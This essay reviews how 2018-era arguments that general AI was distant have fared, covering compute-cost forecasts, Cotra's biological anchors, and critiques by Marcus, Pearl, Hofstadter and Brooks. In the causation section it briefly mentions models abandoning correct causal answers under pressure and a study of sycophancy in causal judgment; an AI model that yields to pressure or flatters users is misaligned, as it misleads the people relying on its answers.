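Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that if the compute used in the largest run grows tenfold a year while the price of compute falls tenfold every four to twelve years, the cost of that run grows tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and asked how much anyone could spend on a single run.

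| Who pays | Most they could spend | Years until the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| A very large technology company | $20 billion | About 3.5 to 4.5 |
| The US government | $200 billion, or 1% of GDP | 5 to 6 |

New kinds of chip that made computing a thousand times cheaper would extend the trend by three or four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy changed drastically. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had recently told a congressional committee that he expected it to continue for five years.

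Brockman also used the trend to argue that AGI might be near. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, thought the same data could just as easily support the opposite view. If compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit had produced less progress than they realised, and the growth would end sooner. In other fields, such as drug development, people see fast-rising research spending as a bad sign. Garfinkel accepted that AI might be different but wanted a good reason to think so.

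The tenfold trend ended almost immediately. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the compute used in the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Growth then resumed at a slower rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts updated in November 2026, puts it at about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. If the old trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run of mid-2025 would have used about 18,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's.

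So Carey was right that the trend would end soon, and Brockman was wrong. But a lack of money did not end it, since the largest runs in 2021 still cost about a thousandth of what Carey thought a technology company could afford.

Garfinkel was wrong to expect that progress would slow along with growth in compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly as many calculations to train as AlphaGo Zero, on the order of 10^23, but it could write essays, translate and answer questions, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Researchers had found something much more useful to do with the same amount of computing, which nobody could have predicted from a chart of compute alone.

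Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, made the argument from cost most bluntly. In July 2019 he said, correctly, that nobody could keep pace with tenfold growth every year (VentureBeat, *Facebook VP*, 2019). That December, when experiments cost seven figures, he said they would never reach nine or ten because "it's not possible, nobody can afford that" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Facebook VP*). Less than six years later, training Grok 4 cost a nine-figure sum, $490 million according to Epoch AI.

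### From a budget to a date

To judge what this much computing might achieve, Carey used milestones such as the compute needed to simulate a human brain through an 18-year childhood. At 10^18 operations a second, that is about 5.7 × 10^26 operations, which the 2018 trend would have reached by early 2022. The field roughly reached it around 2025 instead, with Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. The milestone assumed a learning method as good as a child's, and an AI system that needs far more words than a child hears doesn't meet that condition.

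Another milestone, simulating the evolution of nervous systems, would need at least 3 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, hundreds of trillions of times as much as the childhood milestone. Carey agreed with Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who had studied the question in 2012, that it was many decades away. Their view supported Winfield's belief that evolving a mind would take prohibitive resources, even though they took the prospect of superintelligence very seriously. Carey expected AGI to need much less computing power, since human designers would supply most of the learning algorithm.

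He also thought AGI looked further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet, and offered this as a rough reason to think AGI was more than six years away. The six years ended in July 2024. By most definitions no AGI existed then, so the prediction held.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, turned this kind of reasoning into a full forecast, announced in *Draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra was not a sceptic, and warned that many of the report's numbers were still in flux. The first of the report's two parts estimates how many calculations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the number, so Cotra used several "biological anchors". Some started from the capacity of a human brain and varied how far ahead the system would have to plan, from seconds to years. The most demanding counted every calculation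 in every animal brain throughout evolution. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and left 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, as Epoch AI explains.

The second part projects when somebody could afford that many calculations. It combines the falling price of computing, the growing willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods that get the same result from fewer calculations). The report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra described the original median as about 2050 and gave a new median of 2040.

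### The term that Cotra got wrong

In early 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* checked these projections, using John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had come close on both spending and price, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But the report assumed that training methods would become 30% more efficient each year, while the measured figure was about 200%.

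Cotra had relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's results had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined task than on general ability. Later research suggested the opposite. Matching AlexNet was a simple task on which researchers had already made most of the easy gains, and methods at the frontier improved much faster. Cotra had acknowledged that this part of the model had received the least work.

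"Effective compute" is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies effective compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

The other forecasters' assumptions can be expressed in the same yearly terms and compared with the measured rates. The energy figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

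| Multiplied each year by | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per joule | 1.26 (Krauss) | 1.4 |
| Calculations per dollar | 1.2 to 1.8 (Carey) | 1.49 |
| Calculations in the largest run | 10 (Brockman) | 5 |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3 (Cotra) | 3 |

People who worried about hardware were roughly right about it. Chips did not improve much faster than they expected, and Brockman overestimated how much training runs would grow. But nearly everyone underestimated how much more researchers would learn to get out of each calculation, and Krauss and Carey left this out of their estimates altogether.

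How much credit Cotra deserves is still in dispute. When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030, which Astral Codex Ten noted was in line with current opinion. But 2030 hasn't arrived, so this shows only that the forecast agrees with others. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* criticised that estimate because Cotra had judged how far AI algorithms lagged behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, whatever the state of AI. The projections of price and spending held and the one for algorithms failed, but the compute requirement and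 the median date of 2052 can't be judged yet.

### What frontier AI costs now

Epoch AI's charts show the cost of training a leading model rising about 3.5-fold a year. Performance per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, and together the two account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth came from higher spending and the rest from Moore's law. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows the record cost of a single training run rising from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions.

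Energy is a small part of the cost of training Grok 4. At Epoch AI's range of electricity prices, the 310 gigawatt-hours used would cost between $25 million and $62 million, at most an eighth of the total. Winfield and Krauss focused on energy, which was the less important constraint.

Meanwhile, the price of generating text at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. A sceptic who looked only at the price of the newest training run would have missed this. Companies pay to train a model once and can then sell access to it to very many customers, and fast-growing revenue has persuaded investors to fund the next run.

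Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate it would spend close to $40 billion a year, twice what Carey thought the richest technology companies could put into one run, though Anthropic's figure also covers experiments and serving customers. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, put the large technology companies' expected spending for 2026 alone at $745 billion.

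Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have also promised more than $3 trillion in future payments. Bloomberg counted these commitments in October, and *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the details. Alphabet's commitments exceed $1 trillion, nearly eight times the figure a year earlier. Meta's exceed $800 billion, almost half of it for data-centre leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years. The total includes some commitments unrelated to data centres, such as those for Meta's consumer hardware.

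The sceptics were right that frontier AI would become extremely expensive, but so far they have been wrong that the expense would stop it. Pesenti and others assumed a fixed limit on what anyone would pay, when that limit depended on what buyers expected to get for the money.

### Limits that remain

Carey's ceilings may still matter. If the cost of the largest run kept growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach $20 billion in about mid-2028 and $200 billion in 2030. Those dates may be too early, because Poleg finds that the record cost rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026. But growth at anything like these rates cannot continue for long without a much larger economy. In 2018 OpenAI pointed to the world's hardware budget of $1 trillion a year as a distant limit. Spending on AI infrastructure alone is now approaching that amount, and Epoch AI's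 *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that speeding it up further "would require dramatic economic changes".

Heavy investment has already turned free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, negative at Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable businesses in the world. Oracle's turned negative earlier, and the company expects it to be positive again by 2028, partly by having suppliers provide finance and customers pay in advance. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That could change quickly if investors lost confidence, since many of the payments are due years from now.

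Developers will also lose a way to increase training compute without adding chips. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the increase since 2018, but runs beyond about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects training runs for leading models to reach that length around 2027. After that, companies will need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

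More chips need more electricity. The power required to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, and Ostrovsky writes that a single run could need 10 gigawatts by 2030, compared with the 7 or so that the largest power plant in the United States can generate. Developers could spread a run over several sites connected by fibre-optic cable, and Ostrovsky thinks the country will probably supply enough power. Local opposition may be a harder problem, because it can block or delay a site even if the company can easily afford it. When xAI installed gas turbines for the data centre that trained Grok 4, nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis. Many Americans also blame data centres for their electricity bills, though the evidence is mixed. States with many data centres often had smaller price rises than average between 2020 and 2025, but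 an independent monitor attributed to data centres up to a quarter of a 76% jump in wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest in early 2026.

None of these limits would stop progress by itself. If spending on training stopped growing but chips and methods kept improving at their recent rates, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year (1.49 × 3), which is more than the 3.6-fold growth Cotra expected from all sources together. But a freeze in spending might slow those improvements, because researchers need compute to test new methods and chip makers need customers to pay for the next generation of chips.

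## The argument that learning machines lack common sense and understanding

People who argued from cost mostly assumed that enough computing power would eventually produce general AI. In 2018 several well-qualified critics doubted this. They argued that deep learning only finds patterns in examples, and that reasoning, causation and meaning would need something more, however much anyone spent. This was the strongest technical case of the period because it rested on specific failures that others could reproduce.

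### Inside and outside the training examples

Marcus (2018) made the argument most fully that January, in *Deep Learning*. He described deep learning as a statistical technique for classifying patterns that works well when examples are plentiful and new cases resemble the old ones. To show what happens otherwise, he cited an experiment from 1997 in which he had trained small networks to return whatever number they received, so that 12 gives 12. The numbers were in binary, with one unit for each digit, and every training example was even. The networks handled some new even numbers, such as 14, but returned 14 when given 15.

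Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output unit should have been "off" in every training example, and the network learned to keep it off. A person would notice the rule "give back the same number", but the network had picked up only what each digit usually did. Marcus thought this failure to go beyond the range of the training examples caused most of deep learning's faults, and it was his main reason for wanting other methods. He proposed hybrids that would use networks for perception and, for inference, "symbolic" programs, which apply explicit rules to variables as algebra does.

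His ten concerns fairly described the systems of 2018. The marks below show whether each concern still applies to the best systems of December 2026.

| Marcus's concern | Best evidence now | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It needs huge amounts of data | Training uses trillions of word-fragments, but a trained model can use a new word after one definition | Held in part |
| 2. It learns superficially and transfers little to new tasks | One model translates, writes programs and plays unfamiliar games | Failed for text and code |
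| 3. It has no natural way to handle nested structure | Models write and correct long programs, with commands inside loops inside functions | Failed |
| 4. It struggles to infer what a text leaves unsaid | Models answer open-ended questions about long, new documents | Failed |
| 5. Nobody can see how it reaches an answer | Researchers can explain very small networks, but large ones only in part | Held |
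| 6. It makes little use of existing knowledge | Models learn from textbooks and look things up, but nobody can reliably insert a single fact into the weights | Held in part |
| 7. It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation | Models answer many causal questions correctly but may abandon a right answer under pressure | Held in part |
| 8. It assumes a stable world | Weights stay fixed after training, though searches and saved notes supply newer facts | Held in part |
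| 9. Its answers cannot be fully trusted | In October 2026, 14% of chatbots' answers about voting arrangements were wrong or out of date | Held |
| 10. It is hard to build dependable products with | Companies build many products on models, but can only test their behaviour, not guarantee it | Held in part |

The concerns about what these systems could do have held up worst, and the concerns about whether people can understand and rely on them have held up best.

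Marcus illustrated the first concern with an invented word, "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition once can say whether they have a schmister. The networks of 2018 had no way to learn from a definition. Language models can use one in the prompt immediately, without any change to their weights, because everything in the prompt affects the next prediction. He illustrated the sixth concern by asking how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes, and whether to study mathematics or neuroscience. "No training set will tell us that," he wrote. Language models trained on ordinary internet text, none of it written for this purpose, turned out to give useful answers to both questions.

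### Roosters and firing squads

Judea Pearl, who led the effort in the 1980s to make machines reason with probabilities, thought the missing ingredient was causation. Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) reported his view that AI had been stuck for decades. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote in The Wall Street Journal that machine-learning programs couldn't determine whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise or the other way round.

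Their book *The Book of Why* (2018) arranges questions on a "ladder of causation". The bottom rung is for questions about association, such as how likely a sunrise is when the rooster has crowed. The middle rung is for questions about intervention, such as what would happen if somebody gagged the rooster. The top rung is for counterfactuals, such as whether the sun would have risen this morning if the rooster had kept quiet.

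Suppose a farmer's records show a sunrise after every crow and never without one. Then

P(sunrise | no crow) = 0

The effect of gagging the rooster is a different quantity, which Pearl writes with a "do":

P(sunrise | do(no crow))

If crowing caused the sunrise, the chance of sunrise would be 0 when the rooster was silenced. If the approach of dawn makes the rooster crow, the sun would rise anyway. Both theories fit the records perfectly, so more records can't decide between them. This is a mathematical result, so a bigger network can't get round it. Pearl concluded that deep learning had produced "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence", as quoted in Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, and that causal reasoning was the route to general AI.

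Five years later Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked Pearl whether AI was still on the bottom rung. Pearl said that this had changed and that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", according to the extract in *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*. The reason is that a language model learns about crows and sunrises from text by people who already know which causes which, many of whom have explained it, rather than from a table of observations. Briglia, in *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*, reports that Pearl still didn't count this as learning causality from data alone, and called the models' output a "salad of rumors".

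In Pearl's best-known puzzle, a captain signals a firing squad, two soldiers fire, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. Would the prisoner have lived if one soldier had held his fire? The answer is no, because the other would still have fired. In *From Correlation to Counterfactuals*, morningstar-daemon (2025) found that GPT-5 solved the puzzle and could set out its causal structure. The blogger attributed this to symbolic interpreters inside the model, but gave no evidence for them. The puzzle also appears in a popular book and in many discussions of it, so one correct answer doesn't show much. Better evidence comes from the programming that agents do every day. An agent that changes one line of a program, runs it again and compares the results is intervening, and the result is data from the middle rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

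Models still make causal mistakes. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) improves models' causal judgements without retraining them, and takes this as a sign that many of the errors come from how models answer under pressure rather than from missing causal knowledge. Pearl's theorem held, but the inference that learning machines would stay on the bottom rung was wrong, and Pearl was unusually quick to accept this.

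### "His car and her car"

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tested Google Translate in a January 2018 essay for The Atlantic, which also appears as ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018). He first gave it a short description of a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". In French, the word for "his" or "her" agrees with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program produced "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the distinction between his and hers. When Hofstadter then wrote a French version that spelled out the owners' sexes, the program translated it back as "his own car and his own car".

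Google Translate also mistranslated a Chinese phrase as "South study walking". Hofstadter didn't know the phrase himself, but he looked it up on the web and learned that it was the title of an aide to the emperor in the Qing dynasty. He said it was a pity that Google Translate couldn't use Google Search as he had.

He was right about the programs of the time. In the same year, Microsoft researchers announced "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. Language Log's *"Human parity" in machine translation* compared this claim with a passage about a car accident, in which Google Translate had rendered "the scenery went flying" as "the decor was worthwhile".

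Hofstadter thought the program failed because its statistics related words to other words and never to ideas. He didn't think a database a million or a billion times larger would solve the problem. That prediction has failed for most ordinary translation. Current models usually distinguish "his car" from "her car", and an agent can look up an obscure title before translating it.

There is also some evidence that larger models contain something like ideas. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that much of the internal activity representing smallness and oppositeness was the same in all three languages, and that other parts of the network then produced the word in the right language. Hofstadter had complained that nobody was trying to build such structures, but training on enough text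 produced them without anyone building them directly.

Unlike Searle, Hofstadter thought a machine could in principle understand. He believed this was "extremely far away" and fervently hoped so. He promised to bow out when a translation program wrote an artistic novel in witty, rhyming verse. That test is hard to grade because critics would have to agree that the novel was artistic. In 2023 he told an interviewer that the progress of language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs.

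Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, made a broader version of the argument in November 2018. Her phone had transcribed "the bareheaded man needed a hat" as "the bear headed man needed a hat". The two sentences sound the same, and only somebody who knows what hats are for can tell which is more likely. A translation program had also mistaken a pig's pen for a writing pen. In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) takes the phrase "barrier of meaning" from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in 1986 whether AI would ever get through it.

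Mitchell was certain that forecasts of human-level AI by the mid-2020s would fall short, and by most definitions they did. But she also thought that getting through the barrier would probably require a step back from ever bigger networks and datasets. Bigger networks and datasets ended up handling her examples, so part of her reasoning was wrong even though she was right about the date.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

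A test is fairer if sceptics design it before they know which programs will take it, since anyone can find a sentence that defeats a particular program. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, proposed such a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2010. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts its history. In the best-known question, a trophy won't go into a brown suitcase "because it is too large", and the program has to choose what "it" refers to.

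The answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", the answer becomes the suitcase. People choose correctly without noticing that "it" was ambiguous, apparently because they know how objects fit into containers.

The sentences come in pairs that differ by a word or two, and the organisers pick one from each pair at random. Any rule that ignores this difference, such as always choosing the noun nearest to the pronoun, gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. It therefore scores 50% on average, the same as guessing, while people score about 95%.

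Writing the sentences was harder than expected. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed three an hour. Both versions of each sentence had to sound natural, and neither could contain a common word association that revealed the answer, such as "racecar" with "fast".

According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the original questions did so in 2018. Scores then rose very quickly:

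| When | What was tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best of six entries in the only official contest, on 60 similar problems | 58% |
| 2018 | First system to beat chance on the original set | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | A language model with extra training | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | A later model with more extra training | 90.1% |

The successful systems were language models. In a simple version of the method, a program replaces "it" with each candidate and checks whether the model gives a higher probability to "the trophy is too large" or "the suitcase is too large".

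Levesque and his collaborators had thought a system would need common sense to do this. Hofstadter had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that the prize would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Another researcher said a smart graduate student could probably crack the test, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the system that reached 72.5%. After systems had beaten the test, Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis, Marcus and another of the test's designers, concluded that these critics had been right. They wrote that the challenge was easy for people and easy to score but did not adequately test common sense.

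Some of the people who chose the test rejected it after a machine passed, which an optimist could call moving the goalposts. But Hofstadter and the others had objected years before any machine came close, and some evidence supports them. Researchers found that word associations gave away the answers to 37 of the 273 standard questions. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, and the answer is easy to guess because people repair roofs, not trees. Others found that models' scores dropped considerably under stricter conditions.

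Those 37 questions can't explain the whole result. A program that got all of them right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%, which is almost exactly the 2018 score but far below 90%. Success also didn't depend on the test-specific tricks Hofstadter had expected. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 88% with no special training on such questions. Many of the questions were in its training text, but excluding them lowered the score by less than three points.

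Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might be to have a system read a long document and answer questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Both are now everyday uses of language models. They also concluded that just because people do a task one way doesn't mean a machine must do it the same way, which applies to Allen and Greaves's argument too.

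### Exams, physics and mathematics

The easy questions of 2018 no longer distinguish people from machines, so researchers have turned to very hard ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) collects about 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists in more than a hundred subjects. Each question has a definite answer, and the organisers kept only those that the leading models of the time got wrong. The best model in the paper scored 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools.

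The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat. The organisers had chosen questions that the earlier models got wrong, and a model with tools can search the web. Some of the official answers were also doubtful, and the exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions. *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 got 68% on the refined set. Phan and colleagues had cautioned that a high score would show expert performance on closed questions, not general intelligence.

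Unpublished questions are a better check on whether models merely find or remember answers. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several of its answers had at first counted as wrong, until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that deep learning only matches new cases to similar old ones. However, a physicist had already chosen each question and made it precise.

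Mathematics has changed the most. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them, and mathematicians had generally not been able to solve these problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*).

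About 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with proofs that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, so it rejects a proof with a sign error. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but they don't have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

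The following month the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and colleagues had used in 2014 as their example of a problem that needs unpredictable insight. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but objected to the idea that AI had done it alone, since Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof runs to 250,000 pages, and Marcus had not heard of any new technique or concept in it. It also relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which didn't generalise to much else.

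The comparison with Deep Blue suits Lean better than it suits Claude. Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software, translates and answers questions about law. But Marcus has a good point about checking, because biology and business have nothing like Lean, and a model's mistakes there are much harder to catch.

### What has held

In 2018 Marcus's examples of unreliability included a 3D-printed turtle that a vision system took for a rifle. Today's errors are usually less absurd and therefore more dangerous, because they look like correct answers. Before the American elections of November 2026, a non-profit tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reports that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or out of date (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, 2026). The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic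 said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test, but the non-profit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

Small error rates matter more for agents, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99^100). The best agents do much better than this on long software tasks, largely because they test their work and go back to fix mistakes, which they can't do when there is nothing to test against.

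Models' abilities remain uneven partly because of how developers now improve them. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. This works best when a program can check the results, as in mathematics and coding. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 physics calculations right but did far worse on the computer work in AutomationBench. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried models on tasks from its own work and found that none met its staff's standard on any of them.

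Learning machines still use huge amounts of data. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion word-fragments, hundreds of thousands of times as many. The Riemann proof also depended on a large body of existing material, mathlib, which hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had spent years writing. The need for so much data matters less than Marcus expected in fields where the text already exists, because developers bear the cost only once. It is a bigger problem in fields with few records, such as rare diseases or the running of a particular factory.

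Models also learn little once training ends. An employee can learn from a mistake and avoid it months later, but a model's weights normally stay the same however many people correct it. Developers can retrain it on new material, but this can damage what it learned before. In practice, software saves notes and puts them back into the prompt. How well this works depends heavily on what the software saves, as the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Saved text can evidently substitute for learning over the length of a game, but it is not yet clear whether it can do so over months in a job.

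### Marcus marks his own work

Marcus returned to the argument in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus. He and Davis had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued it with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus doubted that making such models bigger would help, because he thought size improved their prediction of words but not their comprehension. He suggested that the returns to size might already be diminishing. He also cited a contest in which a symbolic program had beaten the best neural networks by three to one at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time.

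Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly mocked the article. The blogger Scott Alexander replied more usefully that June, pointing out that newer versions of GPT were answering many of the questions Marcus had used to show the flaws of older ones. Alexander expected this to continue. GPT-4 came out the following March and handled most such puzzles.

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus acknowledged "obvious and immense progress" since his article but marked nearly all of its points "still true". Some clearly were. No radiologist had lost a job to deep learning, although Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. But many of the points would have been hard to get wrong. Marcus had written that current systems "frequently succumb to stupid errors", without saying how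 frequently, so any number of errors would confirm it. His grades also call for caution because he was grading himself, and Kurzweil rated his own predictions far more highly than the volunteers did.

In February 2025 Marcus wrote that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI" (Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*). That was true by most definitions. His claim that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns", which he discusses with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, has held up less well. METR (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Better methods may account for much of this, so it doesn't prove that size alone was enough, but it doesn't look like diminishing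 returns.

By October 2026 Marcus was less categorical. He wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026) that the new system could be a real step towards AGI, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever", and that OpenAI had published too little for anyone to tell which. The physics results from the same month make the second possibility less likely, since Lean doesn't check physics calculations, but those results came from a different model.

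In much of this dispute, Marcus says that current systems can't do something and his opponents say that later ones will, and both can be right. Present failures suggest that general AI is far off only if there is some reason to think they will last. Marcus's reason was that networks can't generalise beyond their training examples. Developers largely avoided this problem by widening the range of examples until it covered most of what people ask.

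### Is it still deep learning?

Marcus can reply that today's systems are not the ones he criticised. He insists in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* that he never wanted to abandon deep learning, only to supplement it, and developers have since done so. A model that writes a Python program to do its arithmetic, or submits a proof to Lean, is using the kind of symbolic system he recommended. On this view, the past few years have vindicated him, because progress came when developers stopped relying on networks alone.

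This argument has considerable merit, but it gives the supplements too much credit. Every leading system is still built around a many-layered network whose weights come from training on data, and that network determines what program to write and what to do with the result. Reinforcement learning changes the same weights and was already part of the Atari systems that Marcus discussed in 2018. *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025) likewise places current AI in the long tradition of neural-network research. Networks have also improved a great deal without external tools. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools in November 2025, while the best score ten months earlier was 8%.

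The definition of a hybrid also affects the grade for Marcus's original argument. He counts the search through possible moves in Go programs as symbolic. If using such search makes a system a hybrid, then AlphaGo was already one in 2016, before he wrote that deep learning needed to be supplemented.

We therefore can't yet tell whether Marcus is right that deep learning alone won't reach general AI, and we may never find out, since developers have little reason to build a system without tools just to test the claim. Even if he is right, his claim supports a distant date only if the missing pieces take a long time to supply, which Winfield's list also assumes. Python had existed since 1991 and Lean since 2013, and once language models could write code, developers took a few years to connect them to these tools. Developers have struggled for longer with reliability and learning on the job, so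 these are better grounds for Marcus's 2017 estimate of 20 to 50 years, which puts general AI in 2037 at the earliest.

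## The argument from bodies, robots and real-world use

Marcus, Pearl and Hofstadter each thought that learning networks lacked some kind of reasoning, and Rodney Brooks thought they also lacked a body. By 2014 he had been building robots for about thirty years, at MIT and in his own companies, one of which has now put 55 million cleaning robots into people's homes. That work had convinced him that the physical world is much harder for machines than games or text. He left a better test of his views than any other sceptic of the period, because on 1 January 2018 he turned them into a long list of dated predictions, which he has graded in public every year since.

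### What a body is supposed to add

In his November 2014 essay on Robohub, Brooks used his own product, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, to show that a robot can be useful with little knowledge of the world. A Roomba gets around furniture that someone has moved, and it circles over a patch of floor when its sensors detect dirt in the suction. But its program has no category for people, so it treats a person as another obstacle and can't link the dirt to whoever dropped it. Brooks wrote that researchers had made little progress in decades on the symbol grounding problem, the task of connecting a machine's internal symbols to things in the world.

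He then said that an AI with a will of its own would need a direct understanding of the world, "dexterous hands and/or other tools" better than people's, and enough understanding of people to outwit them. He thought each was much harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after a century of flight. They had done it largely by working out the mathematics of stalling, and faster computers alone would not have been enough. His estimate for AI was "most likely, centuries".

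This forecast was about AI that might choose to turn on people, which is not quite the same as general AI. It applies to general AI only if we also assume, as Winfield did, that a machine needs a body to do most intellectual work. But Brooks's wording leaves room for a machine without a body, since browsers and code editors are "other tools" and AI agents routinely use both.

In 1991, Brooks gave a more careful account of what a body adds, which he repeated in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). A machine is "situated" if it responds to the world around it rather than to a description of it. It is "embodied" if it also acts physically and feels the results at once. A talking robot head that responds to a person's tone of voice is situated but hardly embodied. A robot that helps a frail person out of bed has to be both, because it must notice the person reaching for support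 and control how hard it pushes back. Brooks thinks current methods of training robots mostly leave out these forces and so turn robots into "apps with legs and arms".

### Moravec's paradox

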